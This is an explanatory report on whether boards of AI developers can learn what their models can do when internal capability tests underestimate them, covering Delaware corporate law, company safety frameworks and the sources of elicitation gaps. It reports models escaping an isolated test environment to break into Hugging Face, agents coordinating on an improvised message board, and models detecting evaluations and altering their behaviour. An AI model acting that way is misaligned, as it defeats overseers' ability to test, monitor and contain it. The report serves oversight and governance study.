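# Whether boards of AI developers can know what their models can do when the company's own tests underestimate them

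## How a board comes to know what its models can do

Developers of advanced AI models train them on large amounts of data rather than programming each ability by hand, so they find out what a model can do afterwards, mostly by testing it. The employees who run the tests see the results first. The board of directors, which is responsible for the company as a whole, later sees a much shorter version, and may have to use it to judge whether the company should release the model, restrict it or hold it back. If the tests underestimate the model, directors can read everything they are given carefully and still make that decision with a mistaken view of what the model can do.

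### Directors, managers and committees

A board of directors oversees a company's managers. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board of a company incorporated in that US state manages the company's business and affairs or directs the people who do. The commentary in Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141* describes this as perhaps the most important provision in corporate law, because it gives full power over management to the board rather than the stockholders.

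Most boards of large companies supervise from a distance. Directors meet a few times a year and often have full-time jobs elsewhere. The chief executive and the other officers, whom the board normally appoints, hire the staff, train the models and run the tests. Directors question the officers, approve or reject the biggest decisions, and can replace the officers. Stockholders elect the directors and can usually vote them out.

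At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, stockholders choose the directors together with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose members have no financial stake in the company. The Trust's appointees became a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan joined. He had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. Directors with that kind of background know a heavily regulated industry well, but they still depend on others to explain what a test of a language model measured.

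A Delaware board can give a committee of one or more directors nearly all of its powers, but not the power to change the bylaws or approve matters that the law reserves for a stockholder vote. So one company's safety committee may be able to stop a release while another's only reads reports, and an outsider can't tell which from the name alone.

### Which decisions reach the board

Almost any decision about a model could legally go to the board. The decisions that depend on what a model can do concern its release, its safeguards, spending on testing and security, changes to the company's safety policy, and internal deployment. Internal deployment means use of the model by the company's own staff and systems, even if it is never released to the public.

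In September 2026, OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model after its researchers voiced security concerns, a week after it had paused training of its most advanced models (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In both cases an executive explained the decision to the public. The board's part in such a decision depends on the company's rules, which differ a good deal between companies.

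The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, leaves most of these decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They judge whether the company has assessed the risks adequately and whether its plans can go ahead. They then promptly share the decision with the board and the Trust, along with the underlying report and staff criticisms of it. The board and the Trust must give explicit approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that other developers' models would pose much of the danger anyway. The board also approves changes to the policy itself. On an ordinary release, Anthropic's directors may therefore hear of the decision after management has made it. They could still overrule it, but they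 would be relying largely on a document that the same managers had approved.

OpenAI's framework gives directors a more active role on paper. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports from management, and the board can reverse them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a comparison of twelve developers' policies, found board-level oversight of risk at only three of them and scored nine at 10% or below on this point. Those scores rate published commitments, and a board may well do more or less than its company has promised.

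### Tests, thresholds and reports

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, as distinct from what it usually does. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) breaks these tests into steps. The tester chooses an ability to measure, a task to represent it, the version of the model, and the tools and amount of computing the model may use. The tester then turns each problem into a prompt, compares the output with a standard of success, and summarizes the results with a metric, often a single percentage. For the same version of the model, changing any of the other choices can change the result.

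*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) discusses CyberSecEval 2, a computer security test. Part of it measured how often a model could exploit buffer overflows, a common programming error that lets an attacker write data into memory where it does not belong. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, exploited 5% of them. When researchers on another project, Naptime, ran the same model with better supporting software, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

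Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test showed and what the model can do with better elicitation. In this case the gap was 66 percentage points on one attempt and 95 with repeated attempts, which someone who read only the first result could not have known.

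Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests set a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that completes a task has the ability, but one that fails may either lack it or have been tested poorly, and testers have no principled way to tell which. They accept an easier standard for tests of misuse by people, where testers need to find only what an attacker could find, though this is still demanding if the attacker is a government.

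Companies tie test results to action through capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a safety policy requires stronger safeguards or some other step. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to produce and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For such models, the company commits to filters, controls on access and tighter security.

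Anthropic writes in the policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. There is no fixed score, so experts have to judge from the results, and a director who is told that a model is "below the threshold" is being given their judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for AI research that the company used at the time, but added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective assessments than it would like.

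Anthropic sets out such judgements mainly in its risk reports, which assess the severe risks from its models and are published every three to six months. Each report takes into account models and events up to a stated coverage date. The August 2026 edition runs to 186 pages, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), and describes two successors to Claude Mythos 5, the stronger of them already in heavy use inside the company. A list of limitations begins on page 67 of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, their abilities might change suddenly with scale, and they might recognise tests more often than it thinks. Whether a director learns of these limitations depends a good deal on who writes the summary.

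### The board as a controller

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. In Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*, every controller, human or automatic, needs a process model, which represents the state of the thing it controls. A thermostat's process model is little more than the current room temperature and the temperature someone has set. A sensor keeps the model up to date. If the sensor reads too low, the thermostat keeps heating a hot room, even though everything except the sensor is working as designed.

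People make the same mistake. The captain of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized in 1987, set sail believing that the crew had shut the doors.

Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, analyses a more recent case that is closely relevant to testing AI models. In 2014, a reactor exploded during a restart at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Designers and operators all believed that ethylbenzene, the liquid used to warm up the reactor, could not react with the catalyst inside it. Scientists had once shown this in a test, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the test. Other Shell plants had also had similar incidents without an explosion. Leveson leaves open whether people at Moerdijk never heard about those incidents or thought they did not apply to their plant.

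Leveson counts managers among the controllers, and the description fits a board too. The board's decisions are the control actions, the reports it receives are the feedback, and its process model is what the directors believe the company's models can do. If that belief is wrong, they may approve a release they should have refused, fail to order a safeguard, order it months too late, or lift a restriction too soon.

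Directors do not need a detailed picture of what their models can do. Leveson gives an example from the oil industry, where a refinery manager needs to know the condition of the refinery's safety equipment, while the parent company's chief executive knows far less about each refinery but needs a broader view of them all. No process model is complete, but it has to be complete enough for the decisions that rest on it. Directors of an AI company can skip most test scores, but must know if a model may already be over a threshold.

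Leveson also gives a reason for leaving decisions to managers. Information takes time to reach the top of a hierarchy, so organisations often delegate decisions to people lower down who get it sooner. That is a fair defence of an arrangement like Anthropic's, but delegation works only while good feedback keeps coming. Investigators who examined the losses of a Milstar military satellite and two Mars probes all named a poor transition from close oversight to looser supervision as a factor.

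Unlike a thermostat, a board can pay for a better sensor. One principle from Leveson's book applies directly to boards: "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel." In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the hazard-analysis method that grew out of Leveson's approach to a published safety argument for keeping an AI system under control. Mylius found that the method can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss, but did not deal with directors.

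### From the test to the decision

Information about what a model can do passes from a test to a result, a summary and a board paper before the directors make a decision. Suppose a company tests a new model on a hundred software flaws and the model exploits five. The test log records the score, and also that the model had one attempt at each flaw and no debugging tools. The evaluation team writes that the model showed limited ability under these conditions. The risk report covers the result in a paragraph and concludes that the model is below the threshold. The board paper has room for one line, "cyber: below threshold", and the directors approve the release. Nobody has lied, but the directors were not told that the model had only one attempt at each flaw and no tools, which might have made them ask for another test.

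The chain can fail in five ways.

- The test misses the ability. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. It judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low.
- The ability appears later. The test was accurate on the day, and then someone gave the model better tools or further training.
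- The report is out of date. Under Anthropic's policy the coverage date may fall 30 days before publication and the next report may follow six months afterwards, so a director who relied on these reports alone could be working from a picture about seven months old. (The company also commits itself to publishing a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.) The time between a change in what the company's models can do and the board's learning of it is the reporting lag.
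- The summary distorts the finding, by leaving out a condition or a doubt, or by turning a judgement into a fact.
- The director misreads an accurate paper, for example by taking "the test did not find it" to mean "the model cannot do it".

These faults differ in where the correct information is. When a summary distorts the full report, the report is still in the company's files. When a report is out of date, the engineers who use the newer model every day could correct it. When the test missed an ability, perhaps nobody in the company knows about it, and the files will match the summary.

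*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost 2026) gives some reason to doubt that the obvious remedy, an information right, would be enough on its own. Such a right is a legal or contractual entitlement of a board, committee or director to receive or demand information from the company. Rost compares six arrangements for governing AI, beginning with COMPAS, a program that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its workings are a trade secret, but if a court forced the owner to disclose them, anyone with statistical training could check them. The most advanced models are harder to oversee because some detect that they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. Even full access to a model's training logs and weights (the numbers that training produces) does not solve that problem. Rost rated all six arrangements alone and offers the pattern as a hypothesis.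 For a board, the practical question is which of the five faults a right to information can repair, and what it would take to repair the others.

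## What boards have a right to know, and what such a right cannot supply

Directors already have a broad legal right to inspect the company's files. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, which Counsel Stack reproduces, any director may examine the company's books and records "and other corporate records" for a purpose reasonably related to their position as a director. If management refuses, the director can ask the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's company disputes, to order access, and the company must then prove that the purpose is improper.

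Stockholders have a much narrower right. They can get formal documents such as the bylaws, financial statements, board minutes and the materials directors received in connection with a decision, but they need exceptionally strong grounds to get much more. At the company whose board paper contained only the line "cyber: below threshold", a stockholder with a proper purpose could obtain that paper, while a director could also ask for the test log and find the test conditions missing from the summary.

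Delaware's judges have interpreted a director's right to information broadly. The law firm Morris James describes a director's access as "virtually unfettered" and at least equal to that of the other directors. In a 2019 case that Fox Rothschild summarises, the founder of the pizza company Papa John's wanted to know how he had lost his job as chief executive, and the court ordered the company to produce text messages, as well as emails from other directors' personal accounts.

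To use this right, directors still need to know what to ask for. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains Director Right To Information* concludes from *Chammas v. NavLink*, a 2016 case, that directors should ask for what they really need and not for "all communications", which might include everyday exchanges about ordinary business. At an AI company, a narrow request could miss the first sign of an unexpected ability, which may well be one engineer's casual message to another. The firm adds that such cases are rare because the right is so broad, though another reason may be that few directors want to sue the company they serve.

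Delaware law also makes it fairly safe for directors not to investigate for themselves. Under section 141(e) of the Delaware Code, a director who relies in good faith on the company's records, or on reports from its officers, employees or committees, is "fully protected". The same applies to reports from outside advisers, if the director reasonably believes the matter is within the adviser's expertise and the adviser was chosen with reasonable care. So a director who approves a release because the evaluation team honestly reported a low score faces little legal risk, even if the score was far too low. Part-time directors could hardly do the job without some such protection, but it doesn't correct their view of what the model can do.

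### The duty to keep a reporting system

Directors may rely on reports, but under a doctrine named after the 1996 *Caremark* case, they must also make a good-faith effort to set up and oversee a system that brings the company's central risks to the board. Bafus, Bell and Grasso (2026) warn in *AI in the Boardroom* that a sustained failure to do so can make directors personally liable. Such claims are notoriously hard to win, though one against the directors of an ice cream maker got past the first stage.

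Blue Bell Creameries made almost nothing but ice cream. According to a stockholder's complaint, the company found listeria, a bacterium that can kill, in five tests in 2013 and ten in 2014. Managers received the results, but the minutes of the board's 2014 meetings contain nothing about them. In September 2014 an executive told the directors that an outside sanitation audit had gone well, and they heard nothing else about food safety until the recall. On 19 February 2015, staff at the Texas plant took swabs that tested positive. The board met that same day and again did not discuss listeria. The company began a limited recall four days later. Three people died in the outbreak, and the company eventually recalled everything it had made.

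A lower court dismissed the case because it thought the stockholder was really challenging how well the reporting system worked, not whether one existed. Delaware's Supreme Court disagreed in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019). At that stage, the court had to assume that the complaint was accurate. According to the complaint, Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee and no regular time for food safety at its meetings, and no rule required managers to pass important reports to it. The directors answered that the company had safety manuals, commissioned audits, and discussed operations with the board. Chief Justice Strine replied that managers probably discuss some operational matter at every board meeting of any company, so such discussions could not count as a system for monitoring food safety.

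In 2021 the Court of Chancery allowed a similar suit against Boeing's directors over the safety of its airplanes, after two crashes of the 737 MAX. The case settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) advises boards to oversee such risks and to keep records showing that they did, since stockholders may later demand them. A cautious lawyer could respond less helpfully, by keeping alarming details out of the board papers.

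The capabilities of its models are surely as central to an AI developer as clean ice cream was to Blue Bell. Bafus and colleagues expect that courts may extend the doctrine to AI, particularly where AI is critical to the business, but they do not consider this settled.

A more basic difference between the two cases is that Blue Bell's tests worked. The laboratory found the bacteria and the managers had the results, but the directors did not know. If the laboratory's method had missed most listeria, managers and directors would both have seen clean results, and even an excellent reporting system would only have delivered those results to the board faster.

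### What companies and regulators promise directors

OpenAI's promises are unusually detailed, partly because two state governments negotiated them. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company, and the Safety and Security Committee is a committee of the Foundation's board. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records what OpenAI agreed to when it restructured in October 2025. The committee can in effect approve or reject the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt a model's release even if the model is below the thresholds at which OpenAI's own policy would require a halt. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend every meeting of the company's board and of that board's committees. He also receives everything the company regularly shares with its board, plus anything else it shares with the board about AI safety and security.

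Kolter needs these contractual rights because the chair may not be a director of the company itself. Section 220 gives a company's own directors the right to inspect its records, so it does not seem to cover him. The contract entitles the chair only to what the board receives, so if managers tell the board nothing about a weak test, they need not tell him either. The committee can demand reports from management, but someone must first think to ask for them.

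Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main safety policy, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects them, and the committee oversees the decision. This version dates from April 2025, before the restructuring. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks.

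Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has published neither the contractual language behind the approval right nor the September 2024 resolution that defines the committee's authority. Outsiders therefore can't tell which decisions count as "safety and security". The committee does seem to use its powers. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for information had caused delays on many other occasions. He said the company had not resisted.

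Delaware's attorney general also secured a condition that, within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee, and he has a non-voting observer's seat on the company's board. Christiano has evaluated advanced models for the US government, so the committee now has a member who knows from experience what a thorough test involves.

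Anthropic's directors usually hear of a decision after management has made it, but they get the underlying report and the staff's criticisms, not just a conclusion. These documents contain only what the staff have already found. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an outside review of a risk report. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), it had not done so for the August 2026 edition, and Zvi urged it to ask next time. That edition came out on 14 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and had a coverage date of 15 July. Anthropic does not publish its board papers, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the report the directors saw, or when they first heard of the new models in it.

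Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a Delaware corporation. Under the February 2025 version of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reaches an alert threshold, the company draws up a response plan and submits it for approval to internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council. The framework gives Alphabet's directors no specific role at that point. They have the ordinary rights of any Delaware director, but the framework lets management decide when to tell them that a model has reached a threshold.

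Regulators have said little about what directors must learn. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It asks them to make a committee of the board in its supervisory role, or another suitable independent body, responsible for overseeing systemic risk, and to have someone assure that body that the company's risk processes are adequate. The people with these responsibilities should also have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The company largely decides which test results the supervisors see.

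To apply the Code, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited as the supervising directors for EU purposes. That company provides OpenAI's models in Europe. Material changes to the framework go to these directors and to the Safety and Security Committee, and OpenAI publishes the changes within 30 days. For decisions about particular models, the document refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework, so it does not specify which results the Irish directors see or how soon.

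The same document serves as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI. In CIO Dive's summary, the law requires developers to disclose their protocols for managing risk. Large developers must also describe the internal governance practices that ensure they follow these protocols, but the law does not prescribe those practices. The summaries it requires of risk from internal use go to a state office rather than to the board. The law is more specific about telling directors of warnings from staff. A large developer must give staff an anonymous way to warn of serious dangers, and must share the warnings and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any officer or director whom a warning accuses.

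SB 53 may also give companies a reason to promise less, because a developer that breaks its own published framework risks a penalty. Not For Private Gain accuses OpenAI of writing a document for regulators that is weaker than its older Preparedness Framework. It notes, for example, that the Preparedness Framework includes outside testing as a practice, while the newer document says only that OpenAI "may" seek it. OpenAI says that the newer document meets the legal baseline and that its practices sometimes go further. Both accounts could be true, but a director who wants to hold management to a commitment should check which document contains it.

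### Withheld, scattered or never produced

All these arrangements pass on information, and how much they help depends on whether the information exists and who has it. Managers may have it and keep it from the board. Several teams may each have a piece of it, but nobody has put the pieces together. Or it may not exist, because nobody has run a test that could have produced it.

A right of access works well against withheld information, because the information is in the files, as it was at Blue Bell, and a court can order the company to hand it over. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) recounts that OpenAI's directors gave a lack of candour as their reason for dismissing Altman in November 2023. But to use this right, a director needs some reason to look, and people who are hiding something try not to provide one. A standing rule that certain results always go to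 the board avoids this problem, because the directors do not have to be suspicious first. Access can also correct a distorted summary or an outdated report.

Scattered information is harder. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an isolated testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain has pieced together the weeks before the attack:

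- In May, a team noticed that AI agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages on an improvised message board. The team did not understand the significance.
- On 27 June, responders connected suspicious activity to a particular evaluation, but advised that the company did not need to stop it.
- On 4 July, agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later.

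OpenAI took a week after the attack to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only once Hugging Face had made the break-in public.

A director with complete access to the files at the end of June could have found some of this. But probably no document stated that the models were learning to get out, because nobody had yet drawn that conclusion. The director would have had to draw it from technical records kept by different teams. It is not publicly known whether the Safety and Security Committee heard about the earlier failures.

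Access is useful only if someone has the time and skill to interpret the information. The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have dedicated staff. Asking employees what has surprised them lately may be quicker than requesting documents, but it works only if they feel free to answer. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, told the committee that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI had fired all three from its safety and alignment staff the week before, so they are hardly neutral. Still, the committee could check their claim with little effort by talking to the remaining staff.

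A right of access can't help much if nobody ran the test. OpenAI uses monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it has acknowledged that they did not run on the evaluations in the Hugging Face case. A director who asked for the monitors' warnings from those evaluations would find none, whether or not the reasoning showed signs of trouble.

GPT-4 Turbo first scored low on buffer overflows, and its much higher score came only after other researchers did extra work. Before then, a director who inspected every file the first team had would have found only the low score, consistent with the summary and the board paper.

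Reading the log is still worthwhile. A director may learn from it that the model had no tools or only one attempt, in which case the low score deserves little trust. But the director still wouldn't know the size of the elicitation gap, the difference between what the model did in the test and what it can do. Only another test can begin to measure that, so the useful right would be the right to commission one.

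Giving a board the right to commission tests would take more than putting the word "test" in a committee's charter. The directors, or someone working for them, would have to be able to choose the question and insist on a serious effort to draw out the model's abilities. They would need the strongest version of the model, computing power, skilled people, and results that reach them before the decision, unedited by management. Even then, the test could miss an ability, particularly if the model recognises that it is being tested.

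OpenAI's agreement with California comes fairly close to this. The company must give the Foundation, free of charge, the services and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, which may include models, research and employees. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. On a natural reading, the Foundation could use this clause to have a model tested again. But the agreement does not mention testing, the final say belongs to the whole board rather than its safety committee, and there is no public record of the Foundation using the clause this way. OpenAI has separately begun a pilot with outside assessors, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The Anthropic trust's power to request an outside review is weaker, because a reviewer can criticise the evidence in a risk report without producing new evidence.

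### Whether the duty to monitor already covers this

A corporate lawyer might object that boards need no new right. The law already requires them to keep a working system for reporting the company's central risks. If an AI developer's tests can't detect dangerous abilities, that reporting system does not work, so the directors must already have the right, and even the duty, to order better tests.

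A Delaware board directs the company's business, so a majority of directors can tell the chief executive to repeat an evaluation with better tools, or can hire someone else to do it. The board can also delegate this power to a committee. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets a single director read the company's files without anyone's agreement, but ordering a test takes a vote, and a director who distrusts a reassuring result may well be in the minority.

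The claim about the duty is much weaker. Strine wrote that the court was not examining the effectiveness of a board's reporting system after the fact. Directors have to try to set up such a system, but they have wide discretion over how. He also listed earlier suits that failed. In one, people had died, but General Motors had a system for reporting risks to its board, and the stockholders lost because their complaint amounted to saying that the system should have been better. In another, managers had deliberately hidden the backdating of stock options from the audit committee, and the directors still won. By that standard, an AI developer's board that has a safety committee and reads a regular risk report has probably done its duty, even if the tests behind the report are poor.

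A better version of the objection starts from the rule that directors also breach the duty if they set up a system and then consciously ignore signs that it is failing. Bafus and colleagues apply this to companies that use AI to watch for risks, where directors may have to act if there is evidence that the tool is failing to flag them. The same reasoning could apply to capability evaluations. OpenAI writes in its Frontier Governance Framework that it treats one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. Directors who know this, and know that a particular model had only one weak test, have had some warning.

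It would probably not be enough to win a lawsuit, because the stockholder would have to show bad faith. A director who asked the head of evaluations whether the test was adequate, and believed the answer, could cite section 141(e) as a defense. A court would also consider the question only after something had gone wrong. The threat of liability may make boards more careful in general, but it does not give them a second test in the week before a release.

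Fan and Nguyen propose that the law should require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee. Blue Bell's directors might have heard about the listeria if they had had a similar committee. To learn about abilities that no test has found, the committee would also need the authority and budget to order a test without first persuading a majority of the board. However, Bafus and colleagues caution that directors with their own sources of data may start second-guessing operational decisions that belong to management. Each additional test also takes up skilled staff and computing power, and may delay the release of a finished model.

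Kolter's testimony suggests that a committee can get some of the information it needs without a formal right to commission tests. If a release needs its approval, the committee can withhold that approval until it gets more data, which gives the company a strong reason to supply the data, perhaps by running a new test. This works only while the company wants something from the committee. Once the company's own staff are already using a model, there may be no pending decision for the committee to delay.

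## Why tests understate what a model can do

Repeating a test would mostly give the same result, because much of what lowers a model's score comes from the test's design rather than from chance. A board that can order a second test therefore has to decide what should be different about it.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, start from the simplest theory of human exams. It treats an observed score φ as a true score θ plus a random error ε, which averages out to zero over many exams: φ = θ + ε. For AI models they add terms for things that vary with the test itself. In simplified form:

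φ = θ + s(wording) + r(settings) + g(context) + ε

Repeating a test averages out the random error, ε, but doesn't change the other terms. A company can therefore report a score that has a very narrow margin of error but is still far from what the model can do.

The extra terms can push a score up or down. On hard tasks they mostly push it down, since a missing tool can easily stop a capable model from breaking into a server, while few accidents would get an incapable model in. (Tests can also overstate ability, for example when the answers leaked into the training data.)

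### Weak prompts and tools

A harness is the software that gives a model its task, runs the tools it calls and feeds back the results. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison in which the same model passed between 20% and 80% of 89 command-line tasks, depending on the harness. The harness can therefore still make a large difference with newer models, as it did in 2024, when better software raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 71%.

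Riegler and colleagues planted nine weaknesses in a program and had a very small language model look for them. With a full set of hand-built tools, including pattern-matching rules and a collection of known exploits, the model found all nine. Without the tools, it found none that the researchers could confirm by crashing the program, though it cited the right line of code for two. They reasonably conclude that evaluators often credit a model with ability that belongs to its tools. But an attacker would have tools too, and a company that tested this model alone would have learned almost nothing about what the model and tools could do together.

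Most such losses are smaller, but they multiply. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) give an example with nine choices, such as which tools the model has and whether it may reason before answering. If each choice is slightly wrong and preserves 90% of the model's performance, all nine together preserve 0.9⁹, or about 39%. At 95% each, they preserve 63%. The calculation assumes that the losses are independent, which they call a simplification because one good choice can make up for a bad one. Still, it shows how a competent team could miss more than half of what a model can do without making a serious mistake.

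Readers often can't tell whether testers had switched a model's reasoning on. In Gringras and Salahshoor's audit of academic papers, only about a fifth of those on reasoning models disclosed this. A company's evaluation team should know its own settings, but a director has to rely on the team to mention them.

### Small computing budgets

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and testers usually cap how many a model may use on each task. These caps hide some of what models can do, as tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, have shown. AISI measures a model's time horizon, which here means the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts the time horizon of the best models on cyber tasks at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per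 task, and 14 hours with 50 million.

A cap on tokens lowers scores most on the longest tasks, because the tokens a model needs grow with the time a person would need. AISI estimates thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a week's work. Its simulated attack on a company network, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Testers who stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure for even the strongest model.

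A larger token budget raises scores much more on some tests than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much more than the usual budget on five benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). On FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores by 11.7 percentage points on average, although the researchers used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. Scores rose 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many fields. They rose only 0.3 points on HealthBench, which covers medical conversations, even with more than 600 times the usual budget. The gain was also 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark that testers already run with up to 16 million tokens.

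Results differ even within one field. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a much larger token budget barely improved one model's performance on a set of cyber tasks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found steady gains from larger budgets on simulated network attacks, with no sign of levelling off. The difference may arise partly because weaker models can't make good use of extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually gain more from them than older ones. A company that keeps its token budget fixed to compare successive models may therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last.

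A cap on output can also cause a failure that has little to do with ability. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Claude Opus 5.5 gave no valid answer to one of them because it kept hitting the output limit, but it solved the same problem in a separate run without web access.

### Too few attempts

Suppose a model has a fixed probability p of succeeding at a task on each attempt. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound on the success rate is the highest p that still leaves a 5% chance of n straight failures, and it is close to 3/n for more than about two dozen attempts. After 30 straight failures, the bound is about 10%, so the tester has not ruled out that the model succeeds one time in ten.

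A success rate of one in ten may be enough for someone who can try repeatedly. At that rate, the probability of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. The table gives the exact bound on the success rate for several numbers of failures, and the probability of at least one success in 50 further attempts if the true rate were at that bound.

| Failures, with no success | Upper 95% bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 50 more attempts |
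|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 99.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 78% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |

Long tasks are expensive to run, so testers rarely repeat them enough times to reach the lower rows of this table. McFadyen and colleagues ran each model five times on each task under each condition, and a model that fails all five runs could still have a success rate of nearly one half.

Extra attempts help more when someone can tell which one worked. In the same study, models could submit answers repeatedly, and the researchers counted the best one. On Humanity's Last Exam, this added 25.2 percentage points when the models learned after each submission whether it was correct, and 9.3 when they did not. Someone breaking into a server finds out at once whether an attempt worked, so the larger figure is the better guide for many cyberattacks. A person trying to make a dangerous substance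 gets slower and more expensive feedback, and may get hurt.

This arithmetic works for repeated attempts at one task, but applying it to a benchmark's average score overstates how many questions a model will solve. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models four attempts at each question. On one set of research-level challenges, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 54.6% of attempts and solved 68.5% of the questions at least once. If every attempt at every question had a 54.6% chance of success, it would have solved about 96% of them. The failures are concentrated in questions the model almost never gets right, where a few more attempts make little difference.

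### Refusals and faulty marking

Developers train their models to decline dangerous requests, which makes dangerous abilities hard to test. Riegler and colleagues made 225 attempts to get harmful content out of each of two older models. GPT-4o refused 15% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 57%. If a capability evaluation counted such refusals as failures, more than half of Claude Sonnet 4's results would reflect its tendency to refuse instead of its ability.

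A refusal is useful evidence about a model's safeguards. But users find ways around safeguards, and anyone who steals the model's weights can train the safeguards away, so a test of ability has to measure what the model can do without them. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators may have versions of a model without the safety training, which attackers would lack as long as the company keeps the weights secure. Testers who can't get such a version can at least report refusals separately from wrong answers.

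Testers sometimes mark a model's correct answer wrong. In the physics study by Chandra and colleagues, the best agent, built on GPT-6 Astra, at first seemed to have failed several problems. When the researchers asked the experts who had written those problems to check them, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. The agent had been right in every one of these cases, and its corrected score was 49 out of 50. No model solved the remaining problem, which involved some play on the terms in the question. On problems that take a world expert a day, a disagreement between the model and the answer key is no longer strong evidence that the model is wrong.

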